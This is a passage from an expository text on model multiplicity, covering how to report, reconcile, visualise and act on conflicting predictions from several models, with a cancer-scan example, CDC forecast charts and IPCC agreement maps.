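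Resampling also misses the effects of choices that people make before training. Rewolinski and Yu compared 19 versions of one dataset on children's head injuries, each cleaned by a different student following the same instructions. The same rule for ordering brain scans missed between 0.05% and 0.38% of serious injuries, depending on which version it was applied to. The results varied more between students than between resamples of any one student's data, partly because of a few outliers. An ensemble trained on one cleaned dataset would not show the variation between students.

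### Reporting camps

Where models fall into distinct groups, a summary can report the groups, or camps. The members' predictions go in, and each camp's size and typical prediction come out:

| Camp | Members | Benign | Cancer | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| M1, M2, M3 | 3 | 0.53 | 0.05 | 0.42 |
| M4, M5 | 2 | 0.08 | 0.85 | 0.08 |

One way to find the camps is to measure the distance between each pair of predictions, such as half the sum of the absolute differences across the classes, and put models in the same camp if their distance is below a cut-off. Here the distances are at most 0.10 within camps and at least 0.75 between them. Any cut-off between these values gives the same two camps, which is good evidence that they are real. If five models gave cancer probabilities of 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% and 90%, the camps would depend entirely on the cut-off, and a range would describe the predictions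 more accurately.

All the camps could be wrong, and duplicate models inflate a camp's size just as they inflate a vote count. Still, for this scan, two rows keep nearly all the information in the full table.

Systems that identify groups of models often discard all but one. *Argumentative Ensembling for Robust Recourse under Model Multiplicity* (2025) concerns recourse, advice that tells a rejected applicant what to change to get a different decision. Its method finds groups of models and pieces of advice that don't conflict, then returns the largest group. If two groups tie, for example when four models split two against two, it picks one at random. The paper mentions that reporting all the groups might lead to better-informed decisions, but leaves this to future work.

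### Withholding a verdict

A hospital can also set a minimum level of agreement and send every scan below it to a specialist. With a threshold of 80%, the example scan would get no verdict, because only 60% of the models rank benign first. Five models and three classes allow only four levels of agreement (40%, 60%, 80% and 100%), so the hospital has few meaningful thresholds to choose from. Models that agree can still be wrong, but the hospital can check on past cases how often verdicts that met the threshold were right.

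Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Foundation Models Disagree*, used disagreement among models to rank microscope slides of tissue for pathologists to review. They combined five large image models, each with its own classifier, on seven tasks. Their confidence score gives equal weight to how concentrated the leading models' probabilities are and how similar the predictions are across all models and all sections of the slide.

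The task with the most classes had 30 types of brain tumour. Averaging the five models raised mean accuracy across the types from 71.9% for the best single model to 75.2%, but was slightly worse at ranking which diagnoses most needed checking. Shen and colleagues' method was about as accurate (75.3%) and much better at this ranking. When they accepted slides in order of confidence, the average error rate among the accepted slides was 11.0% with their method and 17.4% with plain averaging.

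It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from disagreement between models, because the second part of the score also varies with differences between sections of one slide. The first part can miss dissent altogether, because when only some models agree, it uses just the two most confident members of the majority. For the example scan, those would be M1 and M2, giving a score of 0.23 out of 1. The score would be the same if M4 and M5 had matched M1 exactly.

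Reporting only "no verdict" also leaves out the reason for the referral. A specialist who receives the models' two conflicting predictions along with the scan knows to look for signs of cancer.

### Reconcile: disagreement as a fault to repair

Another view is that disagreements between models should be resolved. In *Reconciling Individual Probability Forecasts*, Roth, Tolbert and Weinstein (2022) argue that two people who accept the same data cannot reasonably keep two substantially different models, because the cases where the models disagree can be used to show that at least one is wrong. If one model gives a patient a 70% chance of having a disease and another gives 30%, that patient's outcome can't settle which is right, since the patient either has the disease or doesn't. But if the models differ this way on 200 patients, someone can count how many were ill and compare the total with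 each model's predictions.

Their algorithm, Reconcile, takes two models that predict the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, and a set of labelled cases that neither model has trained on. The user chooses how large a difference $d$ matters and what share $s$ of cases may remain in dispute. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. Find all cases on which the models differ by more than $d$. Stop if they make up less than the share $s$.
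2. Split them into cases where the first model is higher and cases where the second is.
3. In each group, compare each model's average prediction with the share of cases whose outcome was yes. The two models' averages differ by more than $d$, so at least one of them must be off by more than $d/2$.
4. Pick the model and group for which the group's size times the squared gap is largest, and shift all that model's predictions in the group by the gap.
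5. Return to step 1 with the corrected model.

Suppose one model gives 200 of 1,000 patients a 70% risk, the other gives them 30%, and 80 of those 200 (40%) turn out to be ill. Reconcile lowers the first model's prediction for these patients to 40%. The models now differ by 10 points, which is within tolerance if $d$ is 20 points.

Each correction reduces the model's average squared error by the group's share of all cases times the squared gap, here 0.2 × 0.3² = 0.018. If $f$ is the prediction, $y$ the outcome and $\Delta$ the gap, the average of $(f-y)^2-(f+\Delta-y)^2$ over the group is $2\Delta\cdot\Delta-\Delta^2=\Delta^2$. Squared error can't fall below zero, so the process must end. For models with average squared errors $B_1$ and $B_2$, it takes at most $16(B_1+B_2)/(sd^2)$ rounds.

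This seems to contradict the finding by Marx and colleagues that equally accurate models can conflict even when none of them can be improved. Roth and colleagues explain that such conflicts persist only while people stick to one kind of model, such as linear classifiers. Reconcile's corrections can produce a different kind of model.

They also stress that the algorithm guarantees agreement but not truth. In Marx and colleagues' example, four classifiers are each right on 75 of 100 cases. Classifiers A and B disagree about the 50 patients who have the first symptom. A predicts yes for all of them and B predicts no, and half of them are yes. Reconcile moves both predictions to 50%, which brings them into agreement and halves their squared error. But the second symptom determines the outcome for every one of these patients, and C and D contain the information needed to predict it. Running Reconcile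 with C and then D would correct all the errors, but a user who had only A and B would see both models agree on 50%.

### Tests of Reconcile and newer repairs

Behzad, Casacuberta and colleagues (2025), in *Reconciling Predictive Multiplicity in Practice*, tested the Reconcile algorithm on five datasets common in fairness research, covering reoffending, crime rates, income, credit and US census answers. They built pairs of models with similar errors whose predictions differed by more than 0.2 on at least 5% of cases. In 4,517 runs, Reconcile finished within seven rounds, although the theoretical limits ranged from 344 to 5,256. Disagreement nearly always fell to zero, and errors fell too.

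With more than two models, the researchers ran Reconcile on one pair, kept one of the corrected models, paired it with the next, and so on. This did better than majority voting and held up well when they replaced some models with random guesses. But plain averaging had lower errors on the crime-rate data, the one task with a numerical outcome. Although Reconcile is meant to remove arbitrary differences between models, its results depended on the arbitrary order in which the models were paired. On the income data, one order ended with an average squared error of 0.155 and another with 0.146.

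Haghighat, Anahideh and Rudin (2026), in *Resolving Predictive Multiplicity for the Rashomon Set*, propose three repairs and test them on 25 accurate models for each of four datasets. Their version of Reconcile starts with the pairs of models that disagree most and accepts a correction only if it reduces the error on held-out cases. It cut the disagreement rate by 91% to almost 100%, with accuracy between 0.7% lower and 2.6% higher than averaging.

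Some of that agreement is built in, because each correction moves a model partly towards the actual outcomes and partly towards the ensemble's original mean. The corrections brought predictions only 1% to 5% closer to the outcomes of similar cases. Haghighat and colleagues acknowledge that reconciling models can't remove a bias they share, since it doesn't make their predictions differ. They propose a second repair to address this, local patching, which shifts a model's prediction when it has been consistently too high or too low on similar cases. Used alone, local patching brought predictions 6% to 14% closer to the outcomes of similar cases but reduced accuracy on all four datasets.

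The remaining repair, outlier correction, changes the data. If a case's recorded outcome strongly contradicts the models' average prediction, the method treats the record as an error and reverses it for training. That makes sense for typing mistakes. But if nearly every model predicts that a rare cancer is benign, the method would relabel it as benign, and the models would then agree because the method had removed the evidence that they were wrong.

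Even a repair that improves the probabilities can make decisions worse, as Du, Ngo and Wu (2024), in *Reconciling Model Multiplicity for Downstream Decision Making*, prove. In a simple version of their example, a hospital treats anyone whose risk of illness is above 50%. There are two equally common types of patient, and in truth the first is never ill and the second always is:

| | First type | Second type | Average squared error | Wrong decisions |
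|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truth | 0% | 100% | | |
| Model 1 | 40% | 20% | 0.40 | half |
| Model 2 | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | all |
| Model 1 after Reconcile | 60% | 40% | 0.36 | all |

Model 1's average prediction is 30%, but half the patients are ill, so Reconcile raises all the model's predictions by 20 points. The model's squared error falls and it now matches model 2, but the hospital treats the healthy patients and leaves the sick ones untreated. Du and colleagues add a step that groups patients by the decision a model leads to and also corrects the predictions within each group.

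### When repair is possible

Correcting the models requires enough known outcomes from the cases on which they disagree. Suppose the hospital finds 300 past scans on which M1, M2 and M3 put the chance of cancer near 5% while M4 and M5 put it above 80%, and 36 of those patients had cancer. The rate is 12%, with a margin of error of about four points either way. M4 and M5 are far too high on such scans, and correcting them gives the next patient a better estimate than either group of models did. If the hospital finds only four such scans, one of them with cancer, the true rate could be anywhere from about 1% to 81%. Adjusting the models to agree on that evidence would hide how uncertain the rate still is.

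Users who demand more agreement also need much more data. By Roth and colleagues' formula, halving the share of cases that may remain in dispute takes roughly eight times as many labelled cases. No amount of past data is enough when the models disagree about something that hasn't happened before, such as whether immunity to a new virus will last.

Singh and Castillo argue that knowing where models disagree can help an institution choose a remedy. Disagreement concentrated in one large, recognisable group is a good candidate for repair, because staff can collect outcomes for that group. For the few people whose predictions still conflict afterwards, Roth and colleagues suggest a panel of experts, or using whichever prediction favours the person. Both options are practical because so few people are involved, but they require the institution to record who those people are and what each model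 predicted.

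## Drawing the predictions of many models

A good drawing lets a doctor see, all at once, the fifteen probabilities that the five models gave for the example scan. Four designs suit classifications, and they differ in what they make obvious, what they hide, and how many models or classes they can show.

### The scan drawn four ways

A shaded table, or heat map, has a row for each model and a column for each class, with darker cells for higher probabilities:

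| | Benign | Cancer | Infection |
|---|---|---|---|
| M1 | ▓▓▓ 0.55 | ░░░ 0.05 | ▒▒▒ 0.40 |
| M2 | ▓▓▓ 0.55 | ░░░ 0.05 | ▒▒▒ 0.40 |
| M3 | ▓▓▓ 0.50 | ░░░ 0.05 | ▒▒▒ 0.45 |
| M4 | ░░░ 0.05 | ███ 0.90 | ░░░ 0.05 |
| M5 | ░░░ 0.10 | ███ 0.80 | ░░░ 0.10 |

Readers can see the two groups of models and follow each model across the classes. But shading is imprecise. With only four shades, M3's 0.50 for benign and 0.45 for infection look different, while M2's 0.55 for benign looks the same as M3's 0.50. A continuous scale of greys removes these jumps, but a 0.1% chance and a 2% chance would both look white. Printing the numbers solves the problem in a small table, but fifty models and thirty classes would need 1,500 cells, which is too many to read. A designer can shrink the table by merging the low-probability classes into "other", though this is safe only if nobody would act on a small chance of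 one of them.

A dot plot gives each class a line from 0 to 1 and marks each model's probability on it. Here each digit is the number of models at that point:

```
           0                  0.5                  1
Benign     --1-1---------------1-2------------------
Cancer     --3-----------------------------1---1----
Infection  --1-1-----------2-1----------------------
```

The split is clearest on the cancer line. The design works well with more models, since a hundred dots still fit on a line if equal values are stacked, but each additional class needs its own line.

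A dot plot of each class's predicted probabilities doesn't show which dots come from the same model. Suppose three models give benign, cancer and infection probabilities of (0.6, 0.3, 0.1), (0.3, 0.1, 0.6) and (0.1, 0.6, 0.3), and a different ensemble gives (0.6, 0.1, 0.3), (0.3, 0.6, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The two dot plots are identical, although the model that favours benign puts cancer at 30% in the first ensemble and 10% in the second. Joining each model's dots with a line shows which belong together, but the lines soon become hard to follow as models are added.

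A stacked vote bar is a single bar, three fifths in the colour for benign and two fifths in the colour for cancer. A page can hold the bars for a hundred scans, and staff can quickly pick out the divided ones. But the bar omits everything that a vote discards. A designer can instead give each model its own bar, divided according to its probabilities. Benign and cancer are then easy to compare across models if they sit at opposite ends of the bars, but infection is harder to compare because it sits in the middle and starts at a different place in each bar. With more than about ten classes, the colours become hard to tell apart.

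In a triangle plot, each corner stands for a class and each point is a model. A model's probability for a class is its point's distance from the side opposite that class's corner, divided by the triangle's height. With benign at the bottom left, cancer at the bottom right and infection at the top, M1, M2 and M3 lie close together near the left side, a little under halfway up, and M4 and M5 lie near the cancer corner. The mean is close to the centre, far from every model, so this design best shows why the mean describes none of them.

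The triangle works for exactly three classes. Four classes would need a pyramid, and software that projects thirty classes onto a flat page can place two models close together even though they disagree about one important class. Identical predictions also overlap, so M1 and M2 look like one model unless the designer labels them.

### Intervals, lines, curves and animations

Forecasts of a quantity need more room, because each member may supply a whole range for each of several dates.

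Side-by-side intervals show each member's range as a separate bar, for one date at a time. *Visual Displays for Communicating Multiple Uncertain Forecasts* (Yang, Wong-Parodi and Fischhoff, 2025) shows ten teams' forecasts of COVID-19 cases this way. Each forecast has a light bar for the 95% range, a darker bar for the 50% range and a black line for the best guess. Because the bars don't cover each other, readers can see how uncertain each member is and how much the members differ, but they can't see how a forecast changes over time.

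Overlaid lines show the height and timing of each model's peak, which an average can hide. Suppose two models each forecast a peak of 1,000 hospital admissions a week, one in early January and the other in early February, and each forecasts 200 in the week of the other's peak. The mean has two peaks of 600. If the hospital can admit 800 patients a week, both models forecast a shortage but the mean shows none. However, the lines usually show only each model's best guess, because readers couldn't tell thirty overlapping ranges apart.

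A bundle of cumulative curves shows each model's full predicted distribution for a single date. A steep curve means a confident prediction, and a wide horizontal gap between curves means the predictions disagree. *More Forecasts, More (Decision) Problems* (Sarma, Hedayati and Kay, 2025) compares such bundles with p-boxes, which show only the band between the lowest and highest curves. With a bundle, readers can see whether the curves fill that band evenly or cluster at its edges, but they need to know how to read a cumulative curve.

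An animation can show example outcomes instead of curves. *Striking a Balance* (2024), a study of ways to draw many forecasts, describes hypothetical outcome plots, in which each frame shows one possible outcome. For an ensemble, software can pick a member at random, sample an outcome from its forecast, show it briefly and repeat. This shows the linear pool one outcome at a time. With the two bell curves centred on 0 and 4, most frames would show values near 0 or 4. Viewers need no statistics to follow the animation, but they have to watch long enough to see unlikely outcomes. At two frames a second, an outcome with a 1% chance appears on average once every 50 seconds. *Examining Interpretation Strategies for Multiple Forecast Visualizations with Two and Four Forecasts* compares these animations with four static designs: medians, 95% intervals, bands of one standard deviation, and density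 plots, which draw each forecast as a curve like the two bell curves.

### How the CDC showed COVID-19 forecasts

During the pandemic, the CDC published both the individual forecasts and the combined one. Yang and colleagues describe its national chart of cases from September 2021, which had two panels. The left panel showed each eligible model's forecast as a coloured line and its 95% range as a coloured band. The right panel showed the combined forecast as a red line and band, drawn over grey lines for the member models.

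Even the left panel didn't show every forecast submitted. The CDC displayed them all until the autumn of 2020, but CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2020) limits the display to those that qualified for the combined forecast. This rule excluded models that gave too little information about their uncertainty. It made the ranges comparable, but readers could no longer see what those models predicted.

The pages also gave one reason the models might disagree. CDC's *COVID-19 Forecasts* (2021) names six modelling groups that made assumptions about how social distancing would change, and lists the rest as assuming that it would stay the same. Readers had to match these names to the lines on the chart. Colouring the lines by assumption would have shown immediately whether the assumptions accounted for the disagreement.

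By late 2024 the design was simpler. A CDC chart of hospital admissions shows each model's forecast as a grey line and the combined forecast as a blue line and band, much like the right-hand panel of 2021. It leaves out the individual models' ranges, so readers can't tell whether a grey line outside the blue band comes from a model with a narrow range or a very wide one.

CDC's current page, *COVID-19 Ensemble Forecasts* (2026), opens with the combined forecast in words and shows individual forecasts only when readers select models to compare. In April 2026 the combined forecast was about 1,600 hospital admissions a week, with a 95% range of 910 to 3,000. According to the page, single models can beat the combined forecast, especially when there are few models.

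Only three groups had submitted forecasts for one of the quantities on the page, the share of emergency visits due to COVID-19, and the combined range was 0.12% to 0.37%. If all three forecasts covered the whole country and the Hub combined them by its usual median, then 0.37% was the middle of their three upper limits, and one group's range may have gone well above it. All three forecasts would easily fit on a chart without readers having to click anything.

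### Showing about eight lines

A chart of forty forecasts is hard to read, but a single band hides the disagreement. *Striking a Balance* proposes designs between these extremes and tests them on weeks of the pandemic with 24 to 44 forecasts. One of them, the Horizon Sampled design, works as follows:

1. Take each forecast's value on the last date, four weeks ahead.
2. Sort the forecasts into eight clusters of nearby values. A forecast far from all the others forms a cluster of its own.
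3. Pick one forecast from each cluster, draw its whole line and leave out the rest.

The clustering method, DBSCAN, groups forecasts that lie close together. For values on a single date, forming eight clusters is roughly the same as sorting the forecasts and splitting the list at its seven widest gaps. The number eight comes from earlier research that recommended showing six to nine lines.

Suppose twelve models make these forecasts for the last date, in thousands of deaths: 4.0, 4.1, 4.2, 4.3, 4.4, 5.5, 5.6, 5.7, 7.0, 7.2, 9.0 and 14.0. The four widest gaps separate them into clusters of five, three, two, one and one, and the chart might show one forecast from each: 4.2, 5.6, 7.0, 9.0 and 14.0. The chart includes the lone forecast of 14.0, which would not show in a median. That forecast may come from the only model that accounts for a new variant, or it may result from a data error like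 the one behind the extreme forecasts for Ohio.

The method in *Striking a Balance* preserves the range of the forecasts on the last date and the gaps between them, but it doesn't show how many forecasts each line represents. It therefore doesn't preserve their full distribution, although the paper presents it as doing so. In the example, the median of the twelve forecasts is 5.55 and the median of the five lines is 7.0, so readers who judge by eye will probably expect too many deaths. Printing "5 models" or "1 model" at the end of each line would correct this.

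Clustering on the last date also merges forecasts that reach the same value by different routes, such as one that rises and then falls and one that stays flat. A related design in the same study, Progressively Sampled, forms clusters on every date and connects two clusters whenever at least one forecast passes between them. This shows the different routes, but it can also make readers see routes that no model predicted. If one forecast goes from high to middle to high and another from low to middle to low, a reader can trace a path from high to middle to low.

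### Maps of agreement

Climate scientists have to show the spread at thousands of places at once. Their usual map uses colour for the models' mean change, in rainfall for example, and adds dots or lines to show how well the models agree. For a long time these marks did not distinguish places where the models all project little change from places where they project large changes in opposite directions. Suppose ten models project the change in rainfall at two places where it typically varies by 20% from year to year. At place A, five models project 2% more rain and five project 2% less. At place B, five project 30% more and five project 30% less. At both places, the mean change is zero and the models are evenly split on its direction.

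Tebaldi, Arblaster and Knutti (2011), in *Mapping model agreement on future climate projections*, showed that a map of model agreement can hide the difference between two kinds of place. In some places, all the models agree that any change will be too small to distinguish from natural variation, so planners can rely on past rainfall records. In others, planners should expect a large change in an unknown direction. A map in the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research, left both kinds of place white because fewer than 66% of the models agreed on the direction of change. When Tebaldi and colleagues applied the same rule to eight runs of a single model, large areas still came out white, even though the runs differed only in their simulated natural variation.

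They proposed testing each model's change against its own natural variation before counting agreement:

1. If fewer than half the models show a significant change, colour the place by the mean.
2. Otherwise, look only at the models with a significant change. If at least 80% of them agree on the direction, use colour and add dots.
3. If fewer than 80% of them agree, leave the place white.

Most of the white disappeared from a rainfall map for the years around 2020. The models had largely agreed that the change would be small, and they predicted significant changes in opposite directions in only a few places.

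The IPCC's 2013 report used a different rule, which hatched places where the mean change was small, and this again treated A and B alike. Zappa, Bevacqua and Shepherd (2021), in *Communicating potentially large but non-robust changes in multi-model projections of future climate*, measured the size of each model's change before averaging, so that opposite changes couldn't cancel out. If model $m$ projects a change $\beta_m$, and $\sigma_m$ is its normal year-to-year variation, their measure for $M$ models is

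$$\gamma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{M}\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{\beta_m^2}{\sigma_m^2} - 2f}.$$

The term $2f$ removes the change that would appear by chance even in an unchanging climate, and is about 0.1 if each year's rainfall is independent of the last. At place B every model's ratio is 30/20 = 1.5, so $\gamma$ is the square root of 2.25 − 0.1, or about 1.5. The map puts open circles wherever $\gamma$ is at least 1 and fewer than 90% of the models agree on the direction. At place A the average squared ratio is only 0.01, less than the correction, so the map puts no circle there. By this measure, 19% of the hatched area on the 2013 rainfall map hid changes that were large on average, as did 58% of the unmarked area.

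The IPCC's next report, in 2021, offered two methods. According to the IPCC's *Atlas*, the simple one draws diagonal lines wherever fewer than 80% of models agree on the direction. The advanced one first asks whether at least 66% of the models project a change larger than natural variation. If they don't, the map has diagonal lines. If they do but fewer than 80% of all the models agree on the direction, it has crossed lines. The rules treat the two places as follows:

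| Rule | Place A (all changes small) | Place B (large opposite changes) |
|---|---|---|
| 2007 report | white | white |
| Tebaldi and colleagues | coloured | white |
| 2013 report | hatched | hatched |
| Zappa and colleagues | no mark | open circles |
| 2021 report, simple | diagonal lines | diagonal lines |
| 2021 report, advanced | diagonal lines | crossed lines |

The simple method therefore still has the original fault. One chapter of the 2021 report uses it for rainfall, while another uses the advanced method. The advanced method can also fail to show that models conflict. If 21 of 33 models project large changes in a place, 11 upwards and 10 downwards, the map marks that place as having no change or no robust change, because only 64% of the models project large changes.

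The marks need a clear key, because one earlier IPCC report used cross-hatching where models agreed and another used hatching where they disagreed. The 2021 report puts lines only over the uncertain areas, so that the colours stay easy to see where the models agree. *Calculation and hatching of the uncertainty in projected delta changes* (Iturbide, 2021) provides code that anyone can use to make these maps and try another agreement threshold.

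### Exploring thousands of models

A Rashomon set can contain far too many models to draw together, so researchers have built interactive tools for exploring them. *VAR* (Jin, 2025) describes one for decision trees. It draws each tree as a dot, positioned by two of the tree's properties and coloured by a third. One example shows 152 trees with similar accuracy. Developers can use the tool to find trees that still perform well when certain information is missing, such as the result of a test that some patients never had. An alternative view interpolates colour between the dots. This makes patterns easier to see, but the colour between two dots is a guess and doesn't represent an actual tree.

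Jin also describes TimberTrek, which arranges similar decision trees in rings that branch outwards, and GamChanger, which is for models that add up a separate curve for each feature. *COVID-19 EnsembleVis* (Srabanti, Marai and Miranda, 2021) presents a tool for examining combined disease forecasts county by county, where they can be much less accurate than at larger scales.

These tools need a list of models to explore, and making one is difficult. Heile, McTavish and colleagues (2026) report in *From Rashomon Theory to PRAXIS* that only 20 yes-or-no features allow about 8.4 × 10¹⁸ possible trees of depth four. Their algorithm builds trees one question at a time. Before exploring a question, it quickly completes a good tree from that point and drops the question if the tree makes too many errors. That tree may not be the best one available, so the algorithm can miss some of the trees that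 belong on the list, but in tests it regularly found almost all of them and was far faster than earlier methods.

People usually do this to choose one model, such as the fairest or the one that best fits a doctor's knowledge. Once a hospital has chosen one, its patients again receive a single prediction, unless the hospital keeps the list of trees and tells patients how many of them disagreed.

### Counting answers written in words

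Language models often reply in sentences, and somebody has to decide which replies mean the same thing before anyone can count them. Suppose that five models answer a question about a photograph of a mole:

| Answer | Grouped by diagnosis | Grouped by advice |
|---|---|---|
| "Benign. No need to do anything." | benign | do nothing |
| "Benign, but have it checked again in three months." | benign | check in three months |
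| "Probably harmless. See a doctor if it changes." | benign | see a doctor if it changes |
| "Possible melanoma. Get a biopsy." | cancer | see a doctor now |
| "I can't judge this from a photo. See a dermatologist." | no diagnosis | see a doctor now |

Three of the five models gave a benign diagnosis, one gave a diagnosis that was not benign, and one gave none. The most common advice, however, was to see a doctor now. A patient who saw only the count of diagnoses might do nothing, which just one model recommended. Both counts are valid, but a display should state whether it groups answers by diagnosis or by advice.

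Software can group answers in several ways. It can compare the exact words, which works for numbers and short names but separates "heart attack" from "myocardial infarction". It can turn each answer into numbers, as in the study of psychotherapy cases, and group answers whose numbers are similar. This handles synonyms, but "safe to take with alcohol" and "not safe to take with alcohol" may get nearly identical numbers. A language model can also judge whether each answer implies the other. "Benign, but have it checked again in three months" implies "benign", but "benign" doesn't imply the check. Grouping answers only when each implies the other keeps these two separate. If an implication in one direction were enough, they would be merged and the advice to have it checked again would be lost.

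Grouping predictions by similarity can also link them in chains. A program might match "400 mg" with "500 mg" and "500 mg" with "600 mg", and so put all three doses in one group. If a language model does the grouping, it may share the ensemble's blind spots and miss a difference that a specialist would notice.

Grouping answers tends to remove their conditions, reasons and degrees of confidence. A program may also discard refusals to answer as unusable, although the refusal here contained sound advice. A display can reduce these losses by showing one complete answer from each group beside the count, letting readers open the others, and giving refusals their own group. Designers can avoid grouping by making the models choose from a fixed list, but then no model can give an answer that isn't on the list.

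### Order, colour, number and labels

The members of an ensemble have to be displayed in some order. Yang and colleagues tried ordering their ten intervals randomly, by width and by best guess. Sorting by best guess makes separate groups of predictions easy to see, because the gap between them appears as a step. But the order then changes from case to case, and a doctor who wants to know what M4 predicted has to search for it. A fixed order that keeps related models together suits people who use the same ensemble every day.

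Colour can identify each member when there are only a few. In *Multiple Forecast Visualizations (MFVs)*, Padilla, Fygenson and colleagues (2022) compared coloured and grey versions of charts with up to fifteen lines, about as many as they could tell apart. Matching that many lines to a key is slow, and colour is more useful for showing which members share a trait, such as their developer or a disputed assumption.

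A chart that leaves out some forecasts should be labeled with the number shown, such as "8 of 43 forecasts shown", and designers should fix the rule for choosing them before seeing the forecasts. Otherwise they could make almost any ensemble appear to agree. The rule should also suit the readers. Officials at a government agency told Padilla and colleagues that they had to see the worst case to plan. If an extreme forecast would squash the others into the bottom of the chart, the designer can cut it off at the edge and print its value there. The CDC's state charts in 2020 and 2021 cut off some ranges, but a footnote referred readers to a data file for the missing values.

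A band's label must give both its percentage and what it describes. The two forecasts centred on 0 and 4 could produce a band from −1.6 to 5.6 for the linear pool, from 0.04 to 3.96 for quantile averaging, or from 0 to 4 for the members' best guesses. Without a label, readers can't tell which of the three they are looking at, and a percentage alone wouldn't distinguish the first two, which are both 95% ranges.

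Leaving out each model's range saves space but can make agreement between models look like certainty. If five models all forecast 1,600 admissions and each gives a range of 900 to 3,000, a chart of their best guesses shows a single line.

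## Choosing an action when the models disagree

A doctor who has seen all five predictions for the scan still has to decide whether to order a follow-up test. Suppose the test always finds cancer if it is there. The test has a loss of 1 and a missed cancer has a loss of 2, on a scale that combines money, discomfort and harm to health. If the chance of cancer is $p$, not testing has an expected loss of $2p$, so testing is better when $p$ is above 0.5.

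A doctor who knows only the mean, 0.37, can decide not to test. The full display makes the decision harder because the test would be a waste if M1, M2 or M3 is right, but well worth doing if M4 or M5 is. Averaging hides this conflict and settles it by giving each model a fifth of the weight.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* compares a set of conflicting predictions to a committee whose members can disagree about what to do. Williamson objects that this leads to paralysis. Defenders reply that if the evidence doesn't settle which option is better, a theory of belief ought to reflect that. The doctor still has to act, since sending the patient home is also a decision. Decision theorists have proposed several rules for such cases, which lead to different decisions about the scan.

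### Four rules applied to the scan

The table gives each action's expected cost under each model. It also gives the action's regret, which is how much more it would cost than the best action if that model were right.

| | M1, M2 and M3 (each) | M4 | M5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of cancer | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
| Cost of testing | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Expected cost of not testing | 0.10 | 1.80 | 1.60 |
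| Regret of testing | 0.90 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret of not testing | 0 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

Write $C_i(a)$ for the expected cost of action $a$ according to member $i$. Expected utility with equal weights means choosing the action with the lowest average cost across the $m$ members:

$$\min_a \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} C_i(a).$$

The average loss from not testing is 0.74, which is less than 1, so the doctor doesn't test. That average equals 2 × 0.37, where 0.37 is the mean probability, so anyone who acts on the mean probability is already following this rule. Its justification is the principle of indifference, under which people with no reason to favour one forecast should treat them all as equally likely to be right.

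Maximin expected utility compares the actions by their worst cases:

$$\min_a \max_i C_i(a).$$

The rule's name refers to utilities, which are losses with the sign reversed, so the rule maximises the minimum utility. The largest loss from not testing is 1.80, under M4, and the loss from testing is never more than 1, so the doctor tests.

The optimism-pessimism rule, also called the Hurwicz rule, puts a weight $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 on the best case and the rest on the worst:

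$$\min_a \left[\gamma \min_i C_i(a) + (1-\gamma)\max_i C_i(a)\right].$$

Not testing scores 0.10γ + 1.80(1 − γ), or 1.80 − 1.70γ. The doctor tests if this is more than 1, which happens when γ is below about 0.47. The rule becomes maximin when γ is 0 and maximax, which considers only the best case, when γ is 1. Sarma and colleagues, who describe these rules, note that people don't usually adopt maximax, although some theorists consider it no less rational than maximin. They also mention a rule that mixes the worst case with the average instead of the best case. Under that rule, the doctor would test unless the average received more than about 75% of the weight.

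Minimax regret means choosing the action whose largest regret is smallest:

$$\min_a \max_i \left[C_i(a) - \min_b C_i(b)\right].$$

Testing has a regret of 0.9 if M1, M2 or M3 is right, and not testing has a regret of 0.8 if M4 is right, so the doctor narrowly decides not to test. When one of two actions has the same loss whichever model is right, as testing does here, minimax regret always gives the same answer as the optimism-pessimism rule with γ at 0.5.

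### When a missed cancer costs more

Now suppose the loss from a missed cancer is 5 instead of 2. With equal weights, not testing has an expected loss of 5 × 0.37 = 1.85, so the doctor tests. Maximin and minimax regret lead to the same choice. But a doctor who acts on the majority label, benign, still sends the patient home, because the label doesn't depend on the loss from a missed cancer.

The most probable class in the mean prediction is no better as a guide. It is cancer, which might suggest testing even when a missed cancer costs only 2 and the test costs more than it is expected to save. The decision depends on whether the probability of cancer exceeds a threshold, which here is the cost of the test divided by the cost of a missed cancer. The threshold falls from 0.5 to 0.2 when the cost of a missed cancer rises from 2 to 5.

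*Regret in Treatment Choice when Welfare Varies with an Uncertain Event* (2025) describes a choice of the same form. Surgeons can remove a tumour that may be malignant, and the operation always eliminates any cancer but does the patient the same harm whether or not the tumour is malignant. Manski (2021), in *Probabilistic Prediction for Binary Treatment Choice*, concludes that a doctor who must make a yes-or-no prediction should predict illness when its probability is above the threshold for treatment, whatever that threshold is. A classifier that always reports its most probable class does not take the treatment threshold into account.

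For the example scan, the rules switch from not testing to testing at very different costs:

| Rule | The doctor tests if a missed cancer costs more than |
|---|---|
| Maximin | 1.11 |
| Minimax regret | 2.11 |
| Equal weights | 2.70 |
| Majority vote on whether to test | 20 |

If the loss assigned to a missed cancer is below 1.11 or above 20, all five models lead to the same action, and the doctor doesn't need to choose a rule. Du and colleagues likewise concentrate their repairs on cases where two models lead to different actions. Marking the threshold on the dot plot can help. If all the dots lie on one side, the models give different probabilities of cancer but lead to the same action.

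### What equal weights depend on

Equal weights are easy to defend if about 37% of past patients with predictions like these in the hospital's records had cancer, because acting on the true rate leads to the best outcomes on average.

Without such records, the result of weighting the models equally depends on which models the hospital happens to run. If a missed cancer is assigned a loss of 2 and the hospital adds two near-copies of M4, the mean rises to 0.52 and the doctor tests. The copies change nothing under the other three rules, which depend only on the range of the predictions.

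Climate science has the same problem on a larger scale. In *Credible Climate Planning Under Uncertainty*, Manski (2026) argues that giving every climate model equal weight, sometimes called model democracy, has no compelling foundation. Weighting the models by accuracy is also difficult, because the IPCC has found no universal, robust method for doing so. Manski adds that modellers combine forecasts partly because they believe policymakers need a single number.

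Sarma and colleagues report another objection, that equal weighting treats disagreement between forecasts like ordinary chance. They cite an example by Gärdenfors and Sahlin in which someone can bet at even odds on three events. Each event has an expected probability of 50%, but the forecasts for two of them are much less certain. Gärdenfors and Sahlin expect most people to take only the bet with the reliable forecast, whereas anyone who acts on the average would treat all three alike. The example shows at most that people dislike betting on conflicting forecasts, not that they do better by avoiding such bets.

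### Worst cases and regrets

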